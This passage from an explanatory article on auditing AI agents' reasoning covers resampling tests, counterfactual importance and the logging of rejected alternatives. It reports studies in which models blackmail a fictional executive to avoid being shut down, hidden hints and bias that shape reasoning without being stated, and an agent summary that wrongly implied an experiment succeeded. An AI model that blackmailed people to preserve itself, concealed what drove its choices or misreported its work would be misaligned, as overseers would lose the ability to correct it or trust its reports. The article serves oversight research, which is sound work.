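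When a consideration is missing from a decision log, the model may have omitted it or may have had no means of reporting it. If "network" was among the reportable contents when the outage agent chose the listener, the agent could perhaps have mentioned it, and a better prompt might have drawn it out. Detecting influences that the model couldn't report would require other methods. Even a reportable thought of the network wouldn't by itself show that the agent had weighed the network test and rejected it. *J-Space* also stresses that the finding doesn't settle whether the model has experiences.

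### How the order varies

The experiments with Qwen3-8B are the best evidence that the order of deciding and explaining depends on the task. When the model reasons about general knowledge questions, its final answer is readable before it has mentioned any option, but when it reasons about whether to speak in a conversation, its decision is not readable until late in the text. With reasoning switched off, the model has already chosen whether to call a tool by the end of the prompt, as it must, because the next token carries out that choice. The experiments' methods differ too much for an exact comparison, but a model that always decided first, or always reasoned first, would be unlikely to produce this pattern.

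Training also matters. Mendi and Bent made their direct classifier by fine-tuning the model behind their reasoning policy to decide without reasoning first. When they turned reasoning back on, the classifier made worse decisions than the original model. They also tried rewarding a reasoning model for depending on its own reasoning, but the dependence didn't measurably increase.

Developers can design a model to write its reasoning before it acts or to explain the action afterwards. Lin, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared the two orders in *Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?*, using models that drive cars or control robots. When the model reasoned first, replacing its reasoning with incorrect text cut a navigation score from 72.14% to 11.84%, so the action depended heavily on the text. When the model acted first, its explanation couldn't have influenced that action. Models that acted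 first performed better on both driving and robot tasks, but they had also trained in that order, so the timing of the explanation may not account for the whole improvement.

In the outage, the model may already have been leaning towards its first check on a familiar error message before it wrote anything. A choice between several causes after a confusing test result may depend more on what the model works out in the text. An engineer who has only the log can't tell whether the model was already leaning towards a query or worked it out while writing, because a fluent paragraph about the listener could precede the query in both cases.

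## Testing a reason by rerunning the decision

An engineer who can still run the agent can test its stated reason for querying the listener. She can restore the context as it stood before the choice, change one thing in it, sample many continuations and count how often the agent still queries the listener. Researchers call this resampling, and it doesn't rely on the agent's honesty or self-knowledge.

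### Deleting "TNS" from the ticket

The engineer has to restore the context from before the model wrote its plan, with the same instructions, tools, retrieved passages, model and settings. In the outage trace, Plan 1 already starts with the listener, so if she keeps that plan and deletes "TNS" from the ticket, the agent will probably follow the plan anyway. She also has to remove any chain of thought that repeats "TNS".

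She then runs the original and edited tickets many times each. A third set of runs, with an irrelevant detail such as the ticket's reference number deleted, would show whether any edit at all changes the agent's decision.

On the original ticket, rule X (work through the layers) and rule Y (react to "TNS") both lead to the listener with probability 0.70. Suppose that with the letters deleted, rule X still does so at 0.70 and rule Y at 0.15, slightly below the 0.20 assumed earlier for other tickets without "TNS". One rerun that picks the listener then favours X by 0.70 / 0.15, or about 4.7 to 1. One that picks something else favours Y by 0.85 / 0.30, or about 2.8 to 1. If k of n reruns pick the listener, the likelihood ratio is

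(0.70 / 0.15)ᵏ × (0.30 / 0.85)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

The table gives some possible results of ten reruns.

| Reruns that pick the listener | Chance of this result under X | Chance under Y | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 0.01% | 35% | 2,500 to 1 for Y |
| 2 of 10 | 0.14% | 28% | 190 to 1 for Y |
| 4 of 10 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 1.1 to 1 for Y |
| 5 of 10 | 10% | 0.8% | 12 to 1 for X |
| 7 of 10 | 27% | 0.01% | 2,100 to 1 for X |

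Ten reruns will usually distinguish between these two rules. If the agent picks the listener in exactly four of them, which happens about 4% of the time under either rule, she has learned almost nothing and should run ten more.

The example assumes that she knows both probabilities in advance, which she rarely will. In practice she would compare the share of listener queries with and without the letters, and small differences take many reruns to detect. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* that 50 continuations on each side can reliably detect a difference of about 0.28 in the worst case, and that a difference of 0.1 would take about 392. The drop from 0.70 to 0.15 would take far fewer to detect.

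### Ideas that come back

The engineer can test a sentence in the chain of thought in the same way. Suppose the agent wrote "I probably lack permission to run a network test" and then queried the listener. She cuts the text just before that sentence and lets the model continue from there. Macar and colleagues turn this comparison into a measure called counterfactual importance:

importance(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tᵢ ≉ Sᵢ) ‖ p(A) ]

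Sᵢ is the sentence under test, and p(A) is the distribution of final actions when that sentence is kept. Tᵢ is the sentence the model writes to replace Sᵢ. The measure uses only continuations in which Tᵢ differs in meaning from Sᵢ (written ≉), and A′ stands for the actions in those continuations. Software compares the meanings by converting each sentence into a list of numbers and measuring how similar the lists are.

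D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution P departs from another, Q:

D_KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(a) ln [P(a) / Q(a)]

The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Suppose the agent chooses the listener, the network test or another check with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 if the sentence about permission stays, and 0.40, 0.50 and 0.10 if a different sentence replaces it. The divergence is 0.40 ln(0.40/0.70) + 0.50 ln(0.50/0.20) + 0, or about 0.23. This figure doesn't show which check the sentence favoured, so the engineer still has to look at the probabilities. Du and colleagues point out that it can also rise because of shifts among outcomes that nobody asked about.

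A more serious problem is that removed ideas come back. The instructions that made the agent doubt its permissions are still in the context, so the agent may express the same doubt two sentences later. The measure then counts that continuation as one without the idea, which makes the idea look less important than it is.

Macar and colleagues therefore measure how hard an idea is to remove, which they call its resilience. They resample from the sentence and search the new text for the closest match in meaning. If the match is close enough, they resample again from that point. The resilience score is the number of rounds the idea survives. Their corrected measure, importance++, uses only continuations in which the idea never returns:

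importance++(Sᵢ) = D_KL[ p(A′ | Tⱼ ≉ Sᵢ for every j ≥ i) ‖ p(A) ]

The correction has a drawback because it selects continuations by what happens after the cut. If the agent turns to the network test early, it has no further reason to consider permission, so that run is more likely to pass the filter. The sentence's absence may then seem to have caused the choice, when the choice actually caused the absence. If an idea almost always returns, few continuations will pass the filter, and the estimate will be unreliable.

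### Self-preservation and blackmail

Macar and colleagues applied these measures to a dispute about motive. In a test scenario that Anthropic published in 2025, a model acts as an email assistant called Alex at a fictional company. It reads that Kyle, the chief technology officer, will wipe it at 5 pm and is having an affair. Some models then threaten to expose him, often after writing sentences such as "My primary goal is survival." Readers would naturally take such a sentence as the motive.

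The researchers used four reasoning models: two from the Qwen family, a Llama-based one and DeepSeek R1. For each model, they collected 20 runs that ended in blackmail and sampled 100 continuations for every sentence. One language model sorted the outcomes into six categories, from accepting the shutdown to explicit blackmail, and also sorted the sentences by function.

The uncorrected measure gave similar values to every kind of sentence. After the correction, sentences about self-preservation had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003, a divergence equivalent to a shift of two to four percentage points in an even choice between two options. They were also the easiest to remove, and disappeared after roughly one to four rounds. Adding such sentences to the text hardly changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences that set out a plan, such as emailing Kyle a threat, had a larger effect.

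This is good evidence that those sentences had little effect in those runs. It is much weaker evidence that the threat of shutdown had little effect, because the emails about the wipe stayed in the context throughout. A model that no longer writes "My primary goal is survival" can still respond to those emails. To test the threat itself, an experimenter would have to edit the emails. Macar and colleagues are appropriately cautious, calling the result a null finding and noting that a model's internal state may differ from its text.

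The importance scores of planning sentences also need careful interpretation. Once the model has written that it plans to threaten Kyle, little remains except to carry out the plan, so that sentence's high score helps locate when the model chose blackmail but doesn't explain why.

### Sentences the model would not have written

Several earlier studies typed in a sentence and observed what changed, instead of resampling. Macar and colleagues call such an edit off-policy if the model would not plausibly have written the sentence at that point. To make an on-policy edit, they have the model generate many candidate sentences at the chosen position and keep those that express the intended meaning.

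They compared inserted sentences with resampled ones in blackmail and whistleblowing scenarios, using sentences expressing doubt, ethical concern or another reason to hesitate. Inserted sentences, whether handwritten or taken from other models or other runs, changed the outcome very little on average. Resampled sentences had much larger effects and eliminated the behaviour for some targets. In the blackmail runs, the model continued without responding to 24.5% of the handwritten sentences, compared with 11.4% of the resampled ones. In one case, the model went straight on to discuss Kyle's keycard after someone inserted "Actually, I'm not sure about this".

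Handwritten text can therefore mislead an engineer who wants to know whether doubt about the listener would make her agent turn to the network. If she adds "But it might not be the listener" and nothing changes, doubt may not affect the agent's decision, or the agent may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit the rest of what it was writing.

The pattern doesn't hold everywhere. On mathematics problems, the models ignored 32.3% of the resampled sentences but only 9.2% of the handwritten ones, perhaps because a correction to a calculation depends less on its surroundings. The maze agent described earlier also readily changed its move when researchers inserted a claim that its second choice was correct. A large effect from an inserted sentence shows that the model can respond to such text, but not that it would ever write it.

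### Influence spread over many sentences

Resampling can also help trace influences that the text never mentions. Macar and colleagues used it to find where in the reasoning an unacknowledged hint takes effect.

Researchers gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint that a professor favoured a certain wrong answer. The model answered each version 100 times. On 40 questions, the hint made the model choose the hinted answer more often by at least 10 percentage points. For each of these questions, the researchers picked one chain of thought that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the professor. They copied its first sentence into a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations, then repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three and so on.

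The share of hinted answers usually rose gradually as the transplanted text grew longer, with no single sentence accounting for most of the increase. The word "Wait", which often introduces a second thought, appeared 30% less often when the model had seen the hint. Macar and colleagues describe this as nudged reasoning, in which the hint slightly biases many small choices about which fact to recall or whether to reconsider. If they are right, an auditor who searches a log for a dishonest sentence may not find one, because every sentence can look reasonable. However, the study selected questions on which the hint worked, so it doesn't show how often hints bias reasoning in this way.

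Du and colleagues used a similar hint and got what looks like the opposite result. They gave a small Qwen model 100 anecdotes and asked whether the writer had behaved wrongly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one step that clearly changed the probability of its final answer. When the prompt added that an expert thought the writer was not in the wrong, only 15% did. The results differ because the hint stayed in the prompt during these reruns and could determine the answer by itself, so the sentences had little effect on it. In the transplant experiment, the hint had been removed and could affect the answer only through the sentences.

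A third study by Macar and colleagues looked for such influence in hiring. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to invite a candidate to an interview for a mid-level IT job. The researchers used eight résumés on which its answer varied, each under four names that suggested different combinations of gender and ethnicity. They generated 500 chains of thought for every résumé and name, and resampled once from each sentence. One continuation says little about one sentence, so they grouped similar sentences and averaged the effect of each group C:

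Effect(C) = average of [ p(yes | text up to and including s) − p(yes | text before s) ] over the sentences s in C

Rerunning the decision separates sentences that cause an answer from those that only accompany it. "Therefore, the answer is no" preceded a refusal 99% of the time but had almost no effect on the answer, because the earlier text had already determined it. When the model reminded itself that the question was only whether to interview the candidate, this raised the probability of a yes by up to 7.5 percentage points. For one résumé, a remark that the candidate was bilingual lowered that probability by 5.9 points.

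Sentences that made a yes more likely also tended to appear more often for the candidates the model favoured, with a modest correlation of 0.25. In a separate analysis, the choice of sentences accounted for an average of 77.5% of the difference between Black female and White male names, although the result was significant for only five of the eight résumés. A reader of any single log would have found ordinary remarks about seniority and skills.

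Some of those remarks had effects a reader would not guess. "So maybe he's overqualified" increased the probability of a yes by about one percentage point in four of the eight résumés, even though it sounds like an argument against an interview. The effect is tiny, but it raises the question of how well anyone can judge from the text which steps mattered.

### Judged and measured importance

Du and colleagues tested this directly. Their measure of a step's importance comes from reinforcement learning, where it is called the advantage:

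A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the probability that the model reaches its original final answer from the text s, and Q(s, a) is the same probability once step a has been added. The step's advantage is Q(s, a) − V(s). In one of the paper's examples, the model reaches that answer in 52% of continuations before a step and in 94% after it, so the advantage is 0.42. In that step, the model suggests that the error may lie in the coordinates of a point. An earlier step in the same solution has almost the same wording but suggests an error in the problem setup, and its advantage is zero.

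The researchers tested small Qwen models on mathematics problems and sampled 50 continuations from every step. They called a step consequential if it changed the probability by more than 0.1, with at least 95% confidence. Only 1.8% of the steps in their main test set qualified. They then asked four language models of the same size or larger to rate the importance of each step, given the problem, the correct answer and the full response.

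They scored each judge by how well its ratings separated the rare consequential steps from the rest. Guessing scored about 0.02, and even a perfect judge would have scored only about 0.6 because the measurements are noisy. The best judge scored 0.065. It ranked steps somewhat better than chance, but not reliably enough to find the consequential steps in a solution.

Training helped, mainly on responses with a wrong final answer. The researchers fine-tuned the same models on measured examples and looked at the 0.5% of steps that each rated highest. In responses with a wrong final answer, 55% to 60% of those steps were consequential, compared with only 8% to 16% in responses with a correct one. Part of this gap may come from an easy cue, since the small models often produced a wrong answer suddenly in their last step. The lower figures are the relevant ones for an engineer reading the log of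 a successful diagnosis.

A second study reaches a similar conclusion by another route. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly alter the numbers in a step, make the model answer at once, and measure how much its confidence in the original answer changes. They do this with the earlier steps intact and again with the numbers in those steps altered too. The average of the two changes, ignoring their signs, is the step's True-Thinking Score:

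TTS(s) = ½ (|change with intact context| + |change with altered context|)

On a standard set of mathematics problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by Qwen3.6-35B scored 0.005 or less, as did more than 30% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Zhao and colleagues call such steps decorative. These steps include some passages in which the model appears to check its own work. Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, which supports the label. But altering a number is an off-policy edit, meaning that the model did not generate the altered text itself. If the model compensates for the error, the step will look less influential than it was.

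It may still be easier to tell which steps matter than the judges' scores suggest. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, call a step important if the model can't reach the correct answer without it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, reading the text, classified steps correctly at most 60% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Probes on the models' activations were right at least 80% of the time, even though they classified each step before the model had written the next one.

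Nikankin and colleagues also had each model read chains of thought that another had written, and probes on the reader's activations did about as well as probes on the writer's. Much of the information about importance must therefore be in the text together with the problem, not only inside the model that did the reasoning, but a judge that simply answers a question about importance doesn't extract it.

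This doesn't contradict the low scores for correct solutions, because the two studies define importance differently. A necessary calculation can't be removed, but its advantage is zero if the model would carry it out in any continuation. The advantage is the better guide to why the agent chose the listener rather than the network, since it identifies the steps that changed the odds. All three studies used problems with a known answer, and an agent's log may be easier or harder to judge.

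### Replaying a whole investigation

A test of the agent's first check can end as soon as the agent issues a tool call, but testing later choices requires something to answer those calls. The live systems usually can't return the original results, because by then someone will have restarted the listener on node 3.

Vispute and Kadam propose mock replay, in which the agent runs again but receives the recorded tool results instead of new ones. They intend it mainly for upgrades. A team reruns a past incident with a new model or prompt and compares the new observations, inferences and verdict with the originals. Vispute and Kadam plan to try this on 50 incidents. An engineer can also use mock replay to test a reason, by keeping the model and editing the ticket.

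Mock replay works as long as the new run makes the same calls as the old one. Suppose that after the edit, 40 of 100 reruns begin with the network test. The original agent never ran that test, so the replay software has no recorded result to return. If it returns an error, many of those agents will probably fall back on the listener, and the replay will show agreement that the software caused. If the engineer discards the 40 runs, the remaining 60 will look more like the original than the full set did. Either way, she loses the runs most relevant to her question.

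Vispute and Kadam don't specify what should happen then. The safest rule is to stop the run at the first unrecorded call and count that call as a different choice. To follow the new path further, the engineer could rebuild the fault on a test copy of the database, which is expensive. She could also have a language model make up a plausible result, but everything the agent did afterwards would depend on that made-up result.

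Recorded results can also be hard to reuse when the calls in the rerun differ slightly from the original ones. If the agent now requests the status of node 3 alone, the recorded result for all three nodes contains the answer, but someone has to decide whether to extract it. If the agent reads a log earlier than it did in the original run, the recorded copy might include information that the log did not yet contain at that point.

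### One past run, overlapping reasons

Reruns measure how the agent tends to choose, but they can also set a minimum on the chance that a reason mattered in a single past run. Suppose that deleting "TNS" reduces the listener queries from 70 to 15 per 100 runs. At most 15 of the original 70 would have happened without the letters, so at least 55 depended on them. The chance that "TNS" made the difference in the logged run is therefore at least 55/70, or 79%. If the number falls only from 70 to 60, the minimum is 14%, and the engineer can say very little about that run.

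Overlapping reasons can hide each other completely. In the invented figures below, the ticket contains "TNS" and a runbook passage also recommends the listener.

| Context | Probability of checking the listener first |
|---|---|
| "TNS" and the runbook passage | 0.70 |
| Only the runbook passage | 0.68 |
| Only "TNS" | 0.67 |
| Neither | 0.20 |

When either of two items is enough to produce the decision, an engineer who deletes one at a time would conclude that neither matters. She has to delete both to find out that either is enough. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues alter the earlier steps as well as the step under test. Each additional item doubles the number of combinations. The letters in the ticket and three retrieved passages make four items, so there are 16 contexts to test, and running each 50 times takes 800 reruns.

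These tests require the original model. Vendors retire old versions, and rerunning the ticket on a successor shows only what the successor would do. The Agent Execution Record includes the model's name and the prompt version, so an engineer can identify the model she needs, but she can't run it once it's retired. In the Hugging Face investigation, even OpenAI's researchers couldn't query the model behind most of the agents. An operator who expects disputes should run the important tests while the model is still available, or use an open-weight model and keep a copy.

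The other practical limit is computation. Du's reasoning model typically took about 300 steps to solve a hard competition problem. Sampling 50 continuations from every step, each on average half as long as the original, produces about 7,500 times as much text as the solution. Doubling the length of the chain quadruples the computation, because there are twice as many starting points and the continuations are twice as long. Macar and colleagues therefore recommend their method for analysis after the fact rather than for live monitoring. An engineer can avoid most of this computation by resampling only where the agent had a real choice, provided the log records those points.

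## Recording the alternatives that were still open

An agent reaches a decision point whenever it has more than one possible next step. A log has to list those steps to mark the decision point, but most logs don't. The outage trace records the listener query and its intent but doesn't mention a network test, so an engineer has to think of that test herself before she can ask why the agent passed over it.

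A live alternative is an option that was still open at a decision point and that the agent might have taken. "Might have taken" has two possible meanings, which can produce different lists of alternatives.

### Considered or chosen in reruns

An option is live in the first sense if the agent considered it in the text it wrote before choosing. It is live in the second sense if the agent chooses it in at least 5% of reruns from the same context, whether or not its text mentions the option. Any such threshold is a convention.

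Suppose the outage agent's chain of thought mentions three possible first checks, and an engineer then reruns the decision 100 times, each time starting before the agent wrote anything.

| First check | Considered in the text | Reruns that choose it |
|---|---|---|
| Query the listener | Yes | 70 |
| Test the network path | Yes | 20 |
| Read the list of recent changes | No | 9 |
| Look up the database's name | Yes | 1 |

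The network test is live in both senses, since the agent mentioned it and would have started there in some runs. The list of recent changes is live only in the second sense, since the agent never mentioned it but would have started there in nearly one run in ten. The name lookup is live only in the first sense. The agent may have had a good reason to reject it, or may have mentioned it only because troubleshooting guides usually do, and the count of runs can't show which.

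The second list depends on where the reruns start. If they start after the agent has written "I'll begin with the listener", nearly all of them will query the listener, and the alternatives will be missing from the list. The engineer also has to decide which tool calls count as the same option. If she treats a status query for node 3 and one for all three nodes as different options, she may split one live option into several that each fall below the threshold.

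Rare options take many reruns to find. If an option has probability p in each rerun, the chance that it never appears in n reruns is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an option with a 5% probability, that chance is 60% with 10 reruns, 8% with 50 and 0.6% with 100.

Both lists can omit a check that any experienced engineer would have thought of. If the agent never mentions the firewall and never checks it in any rerun, it has a blind spot that a record of its open alternatives won't reveal.

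### Pursued, deferred and ruled out

Once the agent has chosen, each option has one of three statuses: pursued, deferred (set aside, but the agent could still return to it), or ruled out (closed for a stated reason). In the outage, the agent pursued the listener query and could reasonably have deferred the network test, because the listener result might make the test unnecessary. If, according to the ticket, the applications connect by numeric address, the agent can rule out the name lookup.

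The difference between deferring and ruling out matters most when the agent is wrong. In the original database run, the agent ruled out a network partition based on a name lookup, which can't show that machines are reachable. A reviewer who sees an option marked as ruled out will probably not look at it again. If the agent had deferred the partition instead, the reviewer would have known that it was still a possibility.

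An alternative's status can also change during a run. A log should keep the old status and the time of the change, because a reader who sees only the final status can't tell which alternatives were open when the agent chose.

### The use of a named rival

Lipton's account of contrastive explanation requires a foil, the alternative that a choice is compared with. If the log lists the network test as a rival, the engineer doesn't have to think of a foil herself.

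*Can Frontier Auto Researchers Reconstruct Human Research Decisions in AI?* (2026) applies the same rule to questions about the choices in a research paper. Each question has to test exactly one choice and contrast it with a plausible alternative, which is stored in its own field. Limiting each entry to one choice would be sensible for logs too, since an entry that covers both which check to run and which nodes to include would mix two sets of alternatives.

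A list of alternatives can also show how close a choice was. Two traces may both begin with the listener query even though the agent would choose it in 95% of reruns on one ticket and 52% on the other. A small change to the prompt could easily reverse the second choice. Bernstein's *Decision log* shows one way to record such margins. Bernstein is a program that routes tasks among AI models, and for each routing decision it logs the winner, the winner's score, and the alternatives, with a score and a reason for each. Ordinary code makes these decisions, so the scores are presumably the numbers the code compared. If a language model writes down a score for the network test, nobody knows whether that number affected its choice.

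The list of deferred checks is also useful if the diagnosis turns out to be wrong. If an administrator restarts the listener on node 3 and the applications still can't connect, a reviewer with the list can go straight to the network test instead of starting the investigation over.

*Beyond FAIR Data* (2026), which deals with records of automated scientific experiments, puts the candidate actions into a formal decision record:

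Dₜ = {Gₜ, Eₜ, Rₜ, 𝒜ₜ, Uₜ, aₜ, τₜ, override, outcome}

Here Gₜ is the goal, Eₜ the evidence, Rₜ the reward or objective, 𝒜ₜ the set of candidate actions, Uₜ their uncertainty or utility, aₜ the selected action and τₜ the latency. The last two fields hold any human override and the result. Most agent logs record the selected action aₜ but not the candidates 𝒜ₜ. The formula lacks separate fields for the reason against each candidate and for what would make the agent reconsider it, and both are worth adding.

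### An entry for the listener decision

The entry below records the agent's choice of first check. The harness sent the listener query at 09:14:09. As before, we assume the ticket states that the applications connect by numeric address.

| Option | Status | Reason | What would reopen it | Time of writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query the listener on all nodes | Pursued | The error comes from the connection layer, and one query covers every node | Does not apply | 09:14:06 |
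| Test the network path | Deferred | Each test covers only one path | All three listeners respond | 09:14:06 |
| Look up the database's name | Ruled out | The applications connect by numeric address | A failing application that connects by name | 09:14:06 |
| Read the list of recent changes | Not mentioned; chosen in 9 of 100 reruns | None recorded | None recorded | 11:30:00, by an engineer |

The harness should supply the timestamps, because a model has no reliable clock. The agent wrote the first three rows three seconds before the query went out, so it can't have adjusted its reasons to fit the result.

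An outsider can check the reopening conditions against later events. If all three listeners had responded and the agent had still not tested the network, it would have contradicted its own entry. The engineer added the last row after her reruns and left its reason blank. If she asked the agent for a reason now, it would produce a new explanation, which would not be evidence of its reasoning at the time.

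The reasons the agent gives in the other rows may not be what drove its choice, but an entry this specific makes them easier to test. The agent's stated reason for putting off the network test is that each test covers only one path. The engineer can change the tool's description to say that one test covers every path, then rerun the decision. If the agent still chooses the network test in about 20 of 100 reruns, the stated reason probably made little difference.

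### Atlas

Evidence about how people use such records comes from research agents, which read papers, propose hypotheses and run experiments for hours at a time. For *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. The agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours.

All 12 researchers found it hard to reconstruct what an agent had chosen and why. One had seen an agent discard promising hypotheses with no visible reasoning. Another discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. A third described cases where the agent had five options and picked one without saying so, a choice that was "a matter of taste". All of them reported delegating more work when they could see that the agent's decisions were relevant. One researcher followed an agent's top recommendation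 80% of the time when it presented options with reasons. People evidently trust an agent more when they can see its alternatives, but that doesn't mean the trust is warranted.

The group then built Atlas, a workspace that displays a finished run as a tree. The root is the research goal, each other node is one turn by the agent, and the branches show the directions it pursued, deferred or ruled out. A reader can click a branch to see the recorded reason.

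The agent itself writes the lines that record deferred and ruled-out options. It runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and works in cycles of five phases, each with its own prompt. The prompt for narrowing down directions requires the agent to begin with what it selected and explain why this serves the goal better than the runner-up. The agent then has to list two or three "Deferred" options with a reason for each, unless only one path is plausible. Options it has rejected for good go under "Ruled out". If the agent tests an easy hypothesis instead of a more central one in the experiment phase, it has to list the central one as deferred. If an experiment fails for technical reasons, the agent may take up a path it deferred earlier, so the list also influences what it does next.

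To evaluate Atlas, the group had 14 researchers each submit two research goals from their own work. The agent ran unattended on each goal for an average of 84 minutes. Each participant reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in an ordinary workspace with a chat panel and a document viewer, spending 20 minutes on each. The group varied which workspace people used first.

| Median rating | Atlas | Ordinary workspace |
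|---|---|---|
| Decision transparency (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 3.8 |
| Making sense of the outputs (1 to 7) | 6.0 | 4.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 8.8 | 12.0 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding what the agent had decided and why, and 13 reported a lower workload. Eight treated the deferred and ruled-out branches as a list of things they could try. One noticed that the agent had tested only two of the four or five hypotheses it had proposed, and chose untested ones for follow-up experiments. Six participants then used Atlas freely for about a week. One of them had believed, based on the chat summary, that an experiment had run successfully, but the tree showed that the agent had never obtained the intended dataset.

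The ordinary workspace contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out options, but in a long narration in the chat panel, where participants often failed to find them. The improvement therefore came from presenting the same information more clearly, and an operator whose agent already writes about its alternatives may gain a lot just by putting them in a fixed place. It is unclear how much of the gain came from the tree, because Atlas also offered six ways of arranging the papers and results.

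All of these outcomes are ratings. One of the three statements behind the transparency score was "I could tell why the agent made the choices it made." Someone could strongly agree after reading a recorded reason that had played no part in the choice. Suh and colleagues didn't test whether the recorded reasons influenced the agent's choices, and they acknowledge that the study doesn't show that people verified the agent's work more accurately. During the week of free use, two participants looked for the reasoning behind branching decisions and found only the trajectory. Suh and colleagues now suggest recording the criteria behind each decision as well.

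### Design rationale

Designers have recorded rejected options for decades, a practice known as design rationale. In 1970, Werner Kunz and Horst Rittel proposed issue-based information systems, which organise a discussion into issues, the positions people take on them, and arguments for and against each position. The listener entry has a similar structure, with the first check as the issue and the options as positions.

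Software engineers know the idea from *A Rational Design Process* (1986). Parnas and Clements argue there that no software project proceeds in a fully rational way, but that designers should write the documents they would have written if theirs had. Their own documents differ from that ideal by recording every alternative they considered and rejected, with their reasons for doing both. They expect designers to need this record within months, weeks or even hours, and maintainers to need it years later.

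Their evidence is a single case, a requirements document for the software of the A-7E aircraft. The document was still in use many years after the software entered service, and testers relied on it to choose their tests. This is good evidence that careful documentation can remain useful, but it doesn't show how much recording rejected alternatives contributed, and it comes from advocates of the method.

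Part of Parnas and Clements's advice would be harmful in an agent's log. When a design changes, they want designers to revise the documents as if the change had been the original plan. They reason that readers want to understand the program, "not to relive their discovery", much as mathematicians publish a polished proof rather than their first attempt. That works well for someone maintaining the program, but an auditor investigating an agent's choice needs to know what happened in what order, including false starts. A tidied record would remove that history.

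### Competing hypotheses

Intelligence analysts have a more formal method for handling alternatives, Richards Heuer's analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH). The analyst lists the hypotheses in columns and the evidence in rows, then rates how consistent each piece of evidence is with each hypothesis. The hypothesis with the least evidence against it is supposed to be the most likely. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* calls the method "surprisingly effective" and recommends it for controversial issues, partly because it leaves an audit trail of what analysts considered.

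Experiments give much less reason for confidence. Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, randomly assigned 50 British intelligence analysts to learn and use ACH or to work without it. The analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, based on 12 facts about him and each tribe's share of the population. By Bayes' theorem, the most probable tribe had a 46% chance of being the right one.

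| Result | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most probable tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Considered how well the facts separated the tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The last row leaves out nine analysts in the control group whose consistency the researchers couldn't assess.

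The trained analysts focused more on which facts were informative but were no more accurate. ACH gives no guidance on population shares, which mattered in this task. Its scoring rule also ignores supporting evidence. In the outage, the rule would rank a dead listener below a network fault, even though four tool results support the first and one mildly contradicts it, while the agent knows nothing about the second. But only five of the 25 trained analysts followed that rule, so it can't fully explain why the group was no more accurate.

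Earlier experiments that Dhami and colleagues review had 27 participants or fewer and produced mixed results. In one, ACH reduced the tendency to favour an initial hypothesis, but only among people without analytic experience.

In one study, nine trained analysts filled in a table of alternatives and then reached a conclusion that didn't match it. An agent could do the same, and a reader who saw only the table would assume it explained the choice.

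The trial provides little evidence about whether naming alternatives is useful. The task supplied all four tribes, and the control group was asked to explain why they had rejected the other hypotheses. Both groups therefore had to consider alternatives, so the trial mainly compared ACH with whatever method the other analysts preferred.

### Invented options and fitted reasons

A log field for alternatives can lead a model to make some up. Runs in the Atlas study averaged 15.9 turns, 22.2 deferred options and 6.2 ruled-out ones. Sixteen turns are roughly three cycles, and each cycle has two phases in which the agent is prompted for two or three deferred options. Following the prompts would therefore account for 12 to 18 of the 22. Many of these may have been real possibilities, but the count reflects the prompts as much as the agent.

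An operator can check the agent's list of alternatives against reruns. In the earlier example, the agent listed two alternatives to the listener query, the network test and the name lookup. Two alternatives passed the 5% threshold in the reruns, but the agent had listed only one of them, the network test. Over many decisions, this check shows how many of the listed options the agent would plausibly choose and how many plausible options it omits.

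An option that almost never appears in the reruns may still be one the agent considered and ruled out for a good reason. The engineer can test this by deleting that reason from the context and rerunning the decision. If name lookups become common once the ticket no longer mentions numeric addresses, the agent probably did consider them.

It is harder to guard against reasons the agent writes to fit a choice it already favors. tianpan.co's *Your Agent's Audit Log Records Everything Except the Reason*, an essay for practitioners, recommends having the agent state its decision and the main factors before it acts, and storing the alternatives it rejected. The essay argues that a reason written beforehand is a commitment rather than a narration, but concedes that it may still not be perfectly faithful.

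An agent that writes down its reasons before acting can still rationalise. The steered models in the experiments by Esakkiraja and colleagues also wrote their justifications before they acted. Rerunning the agent can show which options it chooses and how often, but the engineer still has to vary the context to find out what drives the choice.

### When asking changes the choice

An agent that has to name an alternative may think harder about it and choose it more often. Turning on reasoning greatly changed how often a small Qwen model spoke up in group conversations, so adding a field for alternatives could plausibly affect a choice. An operator can measure this by running the same decision 100 times with the field and 100 times without it. If the share of runs that choose the listener falls from 70% without the field to 55% with it, chance would produce a gap at least that large only about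 3% of the time.

Whether such a change is a problem depends on when the operator uses the field. If it is part of the prompt in every run, the record describes the agent that customers deal with, and the extra thought may improve its decisions. If an auditor adds the field only for an investigation, the agent she observes may behave differently from the one she meant to study.

The operator can also ask for alternatives without influencing the agent's choice. The harness waits until the agent has written its tool call, then copies the context and asks the copy for alternatives before executing the call, so the answer can't draw on the tool's result. But the copy already contains the choice, so the reasons it gives may be a defence of that choice. The operator has to decide whether she would rather risk influencing the choice or recording a defence of it.

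### Which decisions to log

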